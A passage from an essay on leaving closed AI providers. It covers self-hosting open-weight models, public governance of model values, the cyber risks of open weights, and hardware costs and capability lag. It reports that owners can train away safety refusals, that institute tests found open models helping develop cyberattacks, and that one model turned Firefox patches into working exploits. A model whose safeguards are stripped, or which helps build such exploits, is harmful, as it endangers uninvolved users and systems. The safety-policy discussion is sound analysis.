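If most people can't leave, one remedy is to give them more influence over the models they already use. Seger and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Legislatures and regulators could set the rules, perhaps through a new agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. These bodies already have democratic authority, but political fights can delay them, and their authority stops at the border while the models are used worldwide. Online consultations can cross borders, but the participants have usually chosen themselves, so it is hard to claim they represent anyone else.

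Seger and colleagues see more promise in panels chosen by lot. Organisers select ordinary people who together resemble the population of a region, or even the world. Members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question and make a recommendation. A company facing competing pressure from different groups might have a reason to hand a difficult decision to such a panel.

Some companies have tried something similar. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, cite Meta's Community Forums, which asked groups of users to deliberate about company policy, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write principles for training a model. They regard these as first steps and propose a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decision-making. They think democratic processes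 are most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

A process like this could help people who don't benefit from self-hosting. Someone who has never heard of open weights could serve on a panel, and the panel's decision would apply to her even if she didn't serve. Seger and colleagues want people to accept that the process was fair and well considered, even if some dislike the result. The woman who wanted Claude's position on abortion might find that most of the panel would rather Claude didn't share it. She wouldn't get her answer, but Claude would also have to withhold its position from conservatives.

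However, a company can ask for advice and ignore it. The British experiment suggests that an acknowledgement and a promise may do much to calm people, whether or not anything improves. The protest over GPT-4o won its users only a reprieve. Public input would need legal force, or at least a commitment that outsiders can check, to give users much protection. Even then, making one decision for everybody would give up the variety that makes Tiebout's idea attractive.

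Giving the public a say over AI could also lead to limits on self-hosting. Seger and colleagues accept that the public may prefer to restrict access to some models, much as the law restricts certain medicines, and they think such a democratic decision should take precedence over wider access. People who run their own models could then lose that freedom through a vote by people who never wanted it. Defenders of self-hosting would see this as a majority taking away a minority's way out. Supporters of public control would reply that the minority's models can affect everyone else.

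### Leaving together

By contrast, Thomas Hegghammer, an academic who studies jihadist movements, tried for two years to run models on his own hardware and now considers the effort "a bit of a failure" (Hegghammer 2026, *Are local LLMs worth it?*). He wanted to save money, keep sensitive material such as jihadist propaganda on his own machine and use models retrained for specialised tasks. In 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, which gave him 48 gigabytes of memory for running models.

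The models he could run were good, but the ones in data centres were always much better, and the difference grew in late 2025, when it became important for models to use software tools on their own. The strongest model his cards can run at a decent speed is Qwen-3.8-27B. He writes that it is better than any version of ChatGPT from before 2025 and can probably handle 70 percent of the tasks he gives to AI agents. But it takes about 30 seconds to start, and he can't always tell in advance which tasks it can't handle, so he hesitates to use it for important work when time is short. More memory would cost him several thousand pounds.

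The largest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are far too big for his cards, and he estimates that a home system able to run them would cost £30,000 to £40,000. Instead, he pays a company to run open models for him. He says the largest are three to six months behind the flagship commercial models and cost a tenth to a twentieth as much. For almost everything he now uses a version of DeepSeek that costs $0.26 per task, against $7.63 for Claude Fable. That is about a thirtieth of the price, well below the range he gives for open models in general, so other people may save less.

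His provider is TensorX, a European company that promises not to store its customers' conversations and to follow European data-protection law. He trusts it with his taxes, emails and diary, though he admits that a model on his own machine is more secure and works without an internet connection. He still uses his local model to check his archive of 3,000 notes for broken links and formatting errors, a long but simple job that he knows it can do. When the hosted model struggles, he turns to one of OpenAI's flagship models, but he rarely needs to.

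Hegghammer argues that if privacy requires owning the hardware, only the rich will have it, so society should support "collective solutions" in the form of data centres that run powerful open models and protect their users' privacy. He compares them to solar farms, which produce electricity more efficiently than panels on separate roofs because each installation has fixed costs. He suspects that the households with panels are overwhelmingly upper-middle-class, though he has no data and is going by his own neighbourhood in north Oxford, where many homes have them. He also points out that Apple, Nvidia and AMD make money from the dream of running models at home.

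One man's experience doesn't show what self-hosting is worth to other people, especially those who need less from a model than he does, but his argument about cost is sound. A large machine that serves many people spends less time idle than one in a spare room. By his estimate, a club of 100 members could buy a system for the largest models for £300 to £400 each, a fraction of what he paid for two graphics cards. The members would also have to pay for electricity and maintenance, and might have to wait when many of them wanted to use the system at once.

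The solar comparison works less well for values, because electricity is the same whether it comes from a solar farm or a roof, but two AI models can give different answers about abortion. A shared data centre deals with Hegghammer's complaints about price, privacy and performance, but it doesn't bring DeepSeek's answers closer to his views.

### What a shared host restores, and what it takes back

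A hosted open model lets people who cannot buy or maintain a machine leave the closed services. It should also be easier to leave than a closed service, because several companies can run the same weights. A customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another and keep the same model, whereas Claude users can switch only among hosts that Anthropic allows. If ordinary people have a cheap alternative, their threats to leave OpenAI or Anthropic become more believable, which may help those who stay.

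But the users then have an intermediary again. The host's computers process every prompt, and customers can't easily check whether it keeps a promise not to store them. The host can also add its own instructions and filters, close an account, or drop a model that too few people use. A government can order it to do any of these things. The host also has good commercial reasons to run a few popular models for everybody, so a user who wants a model with different values may have to find other people who want the same one.

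Hegghammer's solution is collective mainly in the sense that many customers share the equipment. They have no vote on how TensorX runs it. Organisations can go further by spreading the cost of retraining across their own users, as Thomson Reuters has done with its models. A cooperative could let its members choose the model, decide how to retrain it and elect the people who look after the server. That would combine exit from the large providers with voice in the cooperative, much like the mixture Hirschman recommended to groups. It would also bring back disagreements about values, and outvoted members would need a way to leave.

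Governments can pay for the model as well as the computers. Apertus, the Swiss model that Mozilla singled out, came from two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. Swiss citizens who dislike its answers can ask experts to look for the cause in the training data and ask politicians why the model received public money. But a government that pays for a model may want to influence what the model tells people about the government.

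A community can also build a model for a purpose that large companies have neglected. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, developed speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from recordings that speakers contributed. It restricted access to some of this work, and its licence, which draws on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from the use of their language. Speakers had already seen outsiders profit from what belonged to Māori, and an unrestricted release could have let a large technology company do the same.

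## The view that leaving can put other people at risk

Te Hiku Media restricts access to protect the people whose language it recorded. Critics of open weights worry about anyone who might be harmed by what a stranger does with a downloaded model. Some of a provider's rules are meant to protect people other than the user, and someone who runs her own model can drop those rules along with the ones she disliked.

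The objection draws on the same theory that makes exit attractive. A federation can let its towns differ because their residents live with the results. If a town closes its library on Sundays, its own readers can complain or move, but if it empties its sewage into a river, the harm falls on people downstream who had no part in the decision. Tiebout's model excludes such spillovers. John Stuart Mill drew a similar line for individuals in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may restrain a person to prevent harm to others but not merely for her own good. By this reasoning, people should be free to choose a model's values as long as the effects fall mostly on them.

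### Whose interests a refusal protects

Many of a provider's value choices mainly concern the user, such as how blunt an assistant is, how it frames abortion, and whether it will write a murder scene from the killer's point of view. If a novelist gets the scene she wants, nobody else is much worse off. Other choices protect people who are not in the conversation. Refusing to help someone break into a hospital's network protects the patients, and refusing to help make a virus more dangerous protects almost everyone.

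A rough test is to ask who would be harmed if the model did what the user wants. A voter who prefers a conservative assistant is choosing for herself, but a campaign that uses the same model to write thousands of fake letters from constituents affects other people. Some cases are harder to classify. In computer security, a company looking for holes in its own software asks much the same questions as a thief looking for holes in someone else's. A closed provider can at least look at the customer's account and pattern of requests. Once weights are public, telling legitimate uses from malicious ones can be difficult, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

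Self-hosting does not separate the two kinds of choice either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. This hardly matters for the woman who wants a direct answer about abortion, since she will never ask for help with an attack. It could matter if she shares her retrained model, as members of r/LocalLLaMA often do, because she cannot know what other users will ask it.

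### What a release makes permanent

A closed provider that discovers criminals among its customers can ban them, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses all these options. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual troublemakers. But a determined person can still find another copy. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Owners of downloaded models value this protection from unwanted updates, but it also keeps dangerous models in use.

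Developers train some safeguards into the weights, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, but owners can train them away. In some models they are weak to begin with. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

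How much harm this could do depends on how capable the models are. AISI tested them on 70 short security tasks, the easiest within reach of a data analyst and the hardest requiring deep expertise. It also tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its own index to assess a later model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

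AISI's simulated network had no defenders, so these results are better for comparing models than for predicting what would happen at a real bank. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models can exploit them.

Sometimes defenders have much less time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test involving Firefox. Security fixes for the browser can become public before users receive the update that contains them. In the test, GLM-5.3 reverse-engineered such fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The people at risk in such a case are Firefox users, most of whom have never chosen an open-weight model.

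### Moonshot removes the hacking material

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training texts and later training exercises, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

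Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which asks models to exploit real flaws in software. The table's figures come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
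| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. They also left it scoring below DeepSeek's model, which the version without them would have beaten. But the released version still solves well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Skill at writing programs probably carries over to attacking them, so a developer that wants a good coding model can remove only part of the danger by filtering data.

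Filtering has an advantage over most safeguards because material the developer leaves out of the training data is missing from every copy of the model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples before training was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. They warn that filtering may also remove useful abilities. A security engineer who wants to check her own company's software with Kimi K3.1 Pro would then have a weaker tool because other people might misuse a stronger one.

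### Amodei and the open letter

In July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, American companies argued publicly about what governments should do. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, replied that more scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything.

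In a statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei, who runs the company, wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release for cyber and biological risks and for problems with the model's own aims. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

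His larger worry was that an authoritarian state might build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. In response, he proposed limiting chip sales to China and acting against companies that copy American models by training on their answers at industrial scale. He acknowledged that neither measure has much to do with whether a model's weights are public.

Twenty-five companies and organisations took a different position in an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they thought prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that closed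 models can also suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days, though both mainly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with free models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Their positions are closer than the headlines suggested, because neither side wants a ban and both accept that nobody can undo a release. They disagree mainly about timing. The signatories would wait for evidence of harm before restricting a model, while Amodei would require evidence about its dangers before anyone could download it.

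For the most capable models, Amodei seems to have the stronger argument, since by the time an attack has demonstrated the harm, the weights will have been widely copied. But a rule that treated open and closed models identically could still keep the strongest open ones off the market while the closed ones went on sale. Anthropic could pass a test with a model that is able to plan an attack, provided its filters and monitoring keep customers from using that ability. The same model might fail if the company wanted to publish its weights. Amodei would presumably accept this if the tests justified it, since he thinks testing should settle whether open models are riskier. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer.

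### How much each release adds

Defenders of open weights say a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from the models and other tools that people already have. If DeepSeek's model was already available, an attacker gained little from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone who breaks into computers for a living may also have methods that work well enough without either model.

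This is a fair way to judge one release, but it can miss the combined effect of many. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable. Suppose each of ten successive models solves three percentage points more of a hacking test than the best model before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, yet attackers end up with a model that solves 30 percentage points more. A company that promises only to stay behind the frontier will also move forward whenever its rivals do.

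The defensive uses of open-weight models are a stronger reply. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that these models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. An organisation that cannot send its code to an outside company may have no other way to use AI for this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

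Papadatos's point fits the Firefox test, where the developers had already written the fix and the danger was the delay before users received it. More access to open models would not remove that delay. But defenders can work faster when they have to. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious software vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026 as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess was that more people and resources were going into patching the internet, and he took reports of strained response teams as a sign that the system was working. Closed models can find flaws too, so the wave is little evidence about the risks of open weights.

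Defenders seem to be at a greater disadvantage in biology than in software. Amodei fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. If this difference is as large as he believes, defensive use may justify releasing a model that is good at security but not one that is equally good at virology.

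Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose tiers of release, decided model by model. A developer would open a model only if there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict access or withhold the weights. They point out that open-weight models vary widely. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. Under their scheme, the small models that most people run at home would presumably stay free to download. They recognise the scheme's weakness, which is that there is no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

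### A common floor with free choice above it

The distinction between the two kinds of value choice suggests a compromise. Every model would have to meet a common minimum that ruled out help with serious harm to others, and people could choose freely among all other values. Federations often work this way, with national laws against murder and local rules about parking. Even Nozick's framework for utopia has a minimal state. The minimum would not restrict the woman in the abortion example, because it would not affect how a model discusses abortion.

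Someone would have to decide what belongs in the floor, though, and governments will be tempted to add to it. China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software, which fits the idea of a floor well. But Özcan and colleagues describe China's 2023 rules for generative AI as focusing on matters such as content control. If any government could add what it liked, the floor might include the political framing that people left their providers to escape. A short list limited to mass harm would be safer and probably easier to agree on. Amodei thinks even China might cooperate against biological weapons made with AI, because that is in its interest too.

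Enforcement is harder when people run their own models. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. An authority could learn what someone asks a model on her own machine only by inspecting or monitoring the machine. That would destroy the privacy that led many people to self-host, and it would miss anyone who stayed offline. Bengio and colleagues say it is also uncertain who should answer for harm when someone other than the developer has modified the model.

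A floor would therefore have to be enforced somewhere other than the user's own machine. Developers could test models and filter their training data before release, but this would not affect models already in circulation. So far these measures are largely voluntary, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review scheme does not cover open models. Companies that host open models could refuse dangerous requests, and many users of the largest models depend on a host because they cannot afford the hardware. However, a customer who is refused might look for a less careful host abroad. Amodei writes that testing before release would have to be global to be effective.

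Some protection can also come where an attacker needs something besides a model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep offline backups to avoid having to pay a ransom. Bengio and colleagues give both as examples of measures that help society withstand attacks, but add that there is little evidence on how well such measures work against threats involving AI. These measures have the advantage of not interfering with private computers, and they apply equally to someone using a stolen model or one he trained himself.

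The most dangerous models are far too big for home computers, but models with the same capabilities may eventually fit on them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less before. A host can filter a dangerous model that needs a data centre, but has no control over an equally capable one that someone runs at home.

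## What running your own model costs in money, skill and quality

Whether a model can run at home depends mainly on memory, because a computer has to keep all of the model's parameters where its processor can read them quickly. If they don't fit, the model won't load or will run very slowly. Memory is also the main reason a machine for the largest models costs so much more than one for a small model.

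### The memory rule

A model's size determines how much memory it needs:

*memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8, plus room for context*

Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for releases, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds the numbers and costs some quality. Many people who run models at home choose 4 bits, because the loss is usually modest. At that setting:

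- 27 billion parameters need 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB.
- 397 billion parameters need about 199 GB.
- 2.8 trillion parameters need 1,400 GB.

The smallest of these is the size of the Qwen model that Hegghammer runs on his own graphics cards. The largest is close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro and near the top of the range for open-weight models, which runs from under a billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

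The rule fits manufacturers' ratings fairly well. Constellation Research's *Nvidia DGX Spark now available for $3,999* reports that this small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory can run models of up to 200 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size would take up 100 GB and leave 28 GB for everything else.

But real files are often larger than the rule's estimate. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which should need 408 GB at 4 bits. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, the 4-bit version is about 493 GB, or 4.8 bits per parameter. 4-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the rounded numbers, and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A buyer would be wise to allow about a fifth more than the estimate.

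A model needs memory for its context, which is the text it is working on, including the conversation so far and any documents. It stores intermediate results for every token of that text. For example, a model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words, therefore adds more than 8 GB. Many newer designs need less, but a long document can still use up the memory on a machine that seemed large enough.

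### Which machine holds which model

Gaming graphics cards have fast memory but not much of it. Hegghammer's two cards have 24 GB each. Many computers sold for AI have unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share, so a model can use most of the machine's memory.

The cheapest suitable machines cost about as much as a good laptop. A Mac mini with 24 GB of memory starts at $1,699 and a Mac Studio with 36 GB at $2,499, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New Mac Mini and Mac Studio Are Now Available to Pre-Order* (2026). The computer maker Framework offered a 32 GB desktop from $1,269 in May 2026.

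The price of a machine with 128 GB of memory depends heavily on the chip. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compared six such machines on their makers' American websites on 28 November. The cheapest, built around an AMD chip, cost $3,499.99. Microsoft's machine with an Nvidia chip cost $5,999.99, and the most expensive, from Dell, cost $7,901. The machines also differ in storage, so the chip may not explain the whole price difference.

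For larger models, Barr (2026), in *Framework's Revised Desktop Could Be the Modular Mac Studio of PCs*, mentions a $6,800 mini PC with 192 GB of memory, slightly less than the 199 GB that a 397-billion-parameter model needs. Notebookcheck reports that a Mac Studio starts at $5,499 with 96 GB and that upgrading it to 256 GB adds $4,000. To get more than 256 GB, a buyer has to connect several machines or buy something like Nvidia's 748 GB desktop, which costs almost $91,100 according to TechRadar.

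| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | With a fifth more | Hardware that could hold it | Price in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 16 GB | Mac mini with 24 GB | $1,699 |
| 200 billion | 100 GB | 120 GB | Desktop with 128 GB | $3,500 to $7,901 |
| 397 billion | 199 GB | 238 GB | Mac Studio with 256 GB | $9,499 |
| 816 billion | 408 GB | 490 GB | Four Mac Studios with 256 GB each | $37,996 |
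| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each | $89,196 |

The 128 GB and single 256 GB machines would have little memory left for context, so their owners might have to compress the model further or keep conversations short. Meta's instructions for Muse Spark Open suggest four 256 GB machines or two with 512 GB. Hegghammer's estimate for a home system that could run the largest open models falls between the last two rows.

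### Why memory speed matters too

A model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the computer has to read every parameter that takes part in the calculation. For one user, the time this takes usually sets the speed:

*highest speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token*

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. Framework says its 128 GB desktop has a bandwidth of 256 GB a second. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 13.5 GB, so it could produce at most 256 ÷ 13.5, or about 19 tokens a second. Apple (2026) lists 614 GB and 1.2 terabytes a second for the fastest versions of its two Mac Studio chips, which would allow about 45 and 89 tokens a second. Actual speeds are lower, since no machine uses its full bandwidth all the time.

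Nineteen tokens a second is about 14 English words a second, faster than most people read. But many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits more than four minutes for the answer to begin. The model also has to process the whole prompt before it answers, and the speed of this step depends more on the chip's computing power than on its memory bandwidth. A machine that is fast enough for a short chat can therefore be slow with a 200-page report.

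Some models avoid part of this problem by dividing their parameters into many specialised groups, called experts, and using only a few groups for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. It still needs 199 GB of memory, because the next token may require different experts, but the computer reads only about 8.5 GB per token. On Apple's fastest chip, its limit would be about 141 tokens a second, higher than for the much smaller 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

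Much of a data centre's cost advantage also comes from sharing the work of reading the parameters. It can read them once to generate the next token for each of many customers, while a home computer has to read them all for one person.

### The price rise of 2026

Hardware became much more expensive during 2026. Framework launched its 128 GB desktop at $1,999, but by July Notebookcheck reported a price of $3,449, 73 percent more. Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February because memory was scarce, according to NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). In October it released a version with half the memory, which Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, describes as an attempt to offer something more affordable. But Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*,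 gives its starting price as $4,999, $1,000 more than the 128 GB version cost at launch.

In March, Apple stopped selling the Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. TechRadar reports that the option returned at the end of October for $22,299, up from $9,499 for the previous model with the same memory. The new machine has a faster chip, so not all of the increase is for memory. But upgrading from 96 to 512 GB alone now costs $15,500, compared with $4,000 on the old model.

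The demand for memory comes largely from AI data centres. In *Navigating the volatile silicon market*, a running log of Framework's price changes, the company's founder writes that one rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers contains 17 terabytes of the kind of memory used in thin laptops and small desktops, enough for a thousand laptops (Patel, 2026). Three companies make most of the world's memory chips. They hesitated to build factories after repeated booms and busts, and they now prioritise server memory because it is more profitable.

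Prices have risen most for the largest configurations. In June, Patel raised the price of the 128 GB desktop again but left the 32 GB and 64 GB versions alone. Running a small model at home has therefore gone up in cost less than running a large one. Prices may not fall soon. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the three manufacturers' new factories will reach volume production before late 2027, and that the chairman of SK Group, which owns one of the manufacturers, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

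Hosted models have become cheaper over a longer period. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. This decline may not continue either. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for model-generated text by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Hosts need memory too, but they can spread its cost over many users.

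### When a machine pays for itself

The simplest comparison divides the price of the machine by the money it saves each month:

*months to break even = price of the machine ÷ (monthly bill it replaces − monthly electricity)*

Someone who buys Framework's 128 GB desktop for $3,449 and cancels a $20-a-month subscription would break even after 172 months, or more than 14 years, ignoring electricity. At the desktop's launch price, it would have taken 100 months. If electricity costs $2 a month, breaking even at the current price would take 192 months, and the buyer would probably want a new computer long before then.

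A smaller machine breaks even sooner. The 24 GB Mac mini, at $1,699, takes 85 months. If she needs a computer anyway and would have bought the basic $899 Mac mini, only the extra $800 counts, and she breaks even after 40 months. For someone whose computer already has enough memory, the only expense is electricity, though running the model still takes time.

Heavy use can make the machine pay for itself much sooner. Someone who spends $200 a month on AI would recover its $3,449 cost in about 17 months. At Hegghammer's costs per task, a user would recover that cost after 452 tasks that would otherwise go to Claude Fable at $7.63 each, which takes about six and a half weeks at ten tasks a day.

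However, a desktop computer can't do everything that Claude Fable can. If the user would accept an open model, she should compare the machine with a hosted open model. At the $0.26 per task that Hegghammer pays for DeepSeek, she would need to run 13,265 tasks to recover the machine's price, which would take more than three and a half years at the same pace. Even then, the hosted DeepSeek model is probably better than any model her computer can run.

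Even running nonstop, the machine could write only about 49 million tokens a month at 19 tokens a second. If a host charged an assumed $0.50 per million tokens for the same model, that output would be worth about $25. The owner would still need almost 12 years to break even, not counting electricity. Handling several requests at once, or using a model that reads fewer parameters per token, could raise the output several times over, but few individuals have that much work for it.

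A small firm can share one machine among its staff. Ten subscriptions at $20 each cost $200 a month, so a $3,449 desktop could pay for itself in about 17 months if its model were good enough for all ten employees. But if maintenance takes one working day a month and the firm values that day at $400, it spends more on maintenance than it saves on subscriptions. For many firms, staff time will matter more than the price of the hardware.

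For most people, cost is therefore a weaker reason to self-host than privacy or stability. Someone who mainly wants a model with different values should first check whether a hosted one offers them for a few dollars.

### How far behind the models are

People who leave a closed provider usually give up some quality. One measure of this loss is the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's score.

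*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a common index of AI capability to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

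The lag also depends on when you measure it. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Someone who keeps using the same downloaded model falls further behind until they replace it.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The average gap was eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found a similar lag, 4.4 months, using the length of tasks AI agents can handle, measured by the time a human would need. The length of tasks closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could.

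These figures are for models that few people can run at home. At 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs well over a terabyte of memory, and Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, needs about 550 GB. Someone who insists on using her own hardware will usually have to accept a smaller model.

### The lag on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found the lag of a year or less for consumer graphics cards, and a newer comparison gives a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits, or about 21 GB with the extra fifth, so it would fit on one of Hegghammer's 24 GB cards without much room for context. The hosted version, released on 25 February 2026, scored 144.9 in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, scored about 147, which puts the Qwen model about ten months behind.

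The estimate is rough because Epoch AI's margin of error for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, wide enough to change the lag by several months. Running the model at 4 bits would also make it slightly worse than the hosted version that Epoch AI scored. If the doubling time in Mozilla's calculation applied here, a ten-month lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks about three and a half times as long as those the Qwen model could handle.

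A larger machine doesn't always help much. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 scored 146.1 on the same index, barely one point above the 35-billion-parameter version, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. By this measure, a buyer who spent $9,499 on a machine for the larger version might notice little improvement, although large models tend to know more obscure facts.

In September, Mozilla compared the best open model for each level of hardware, using a different index, and found bigger differences. The best model that ran on a single server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that ran on a single graphics card was 23 points below. That card may not be one that people have at home, so the loss for a hobbyist could be greater. The two results are compatible because other developers' large models scored much higher than Alibaba's.

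Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Long documents were a particular weakness of open models in Mozilla's figures. In a test of finding several facts hidden in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89 percent of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro only 41 percent. On professional work such as reports and analyses, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. That means it would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons, so users would still often prefer Kimi's version.

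For everyday work, the difference may hardly matter. Gillin quotes Dhruv Amin, whose company sells an AI app builder, as saying that using the best models for every task is like "chartering a jet to cross the street". Another executive told Gillin that open and closed models were almost equally accurate in his company's test of routine business tasks. Both men sell software that runs on such models, so they have reason to recommend cheaper ones, but they seem right about simple requests.

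It probably applies to most complaints about values too. The woman who wanted a direct answer about abortion doesn't need a model that can work alone for a day. A model ten months behind the frontier can explain the arguments about abortion and give a position, if it doesn't refuse. The lag matters more to a programmer who dislikes Claude's politics but uses Claude mainly to write software.

### From a download to a working assistant

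Someone with a suitable computer can get a small model working in an afternoon. She has to:

1. Choose a model that does what she needs, fits in memory and has an acceptable licence.
2. Install a program that runs models, such as LM Studio, which provides a chat window and a searchable list of downloads.
3. Pick a quantised version. A popular model may come in a dozen, with names that mean little to a beginner.
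4. Download the file, which is often 15 to 20 GB for a model of this size.
5. Set the length of context and, if she likes, write the standing instructions that a provider would otherwise write.

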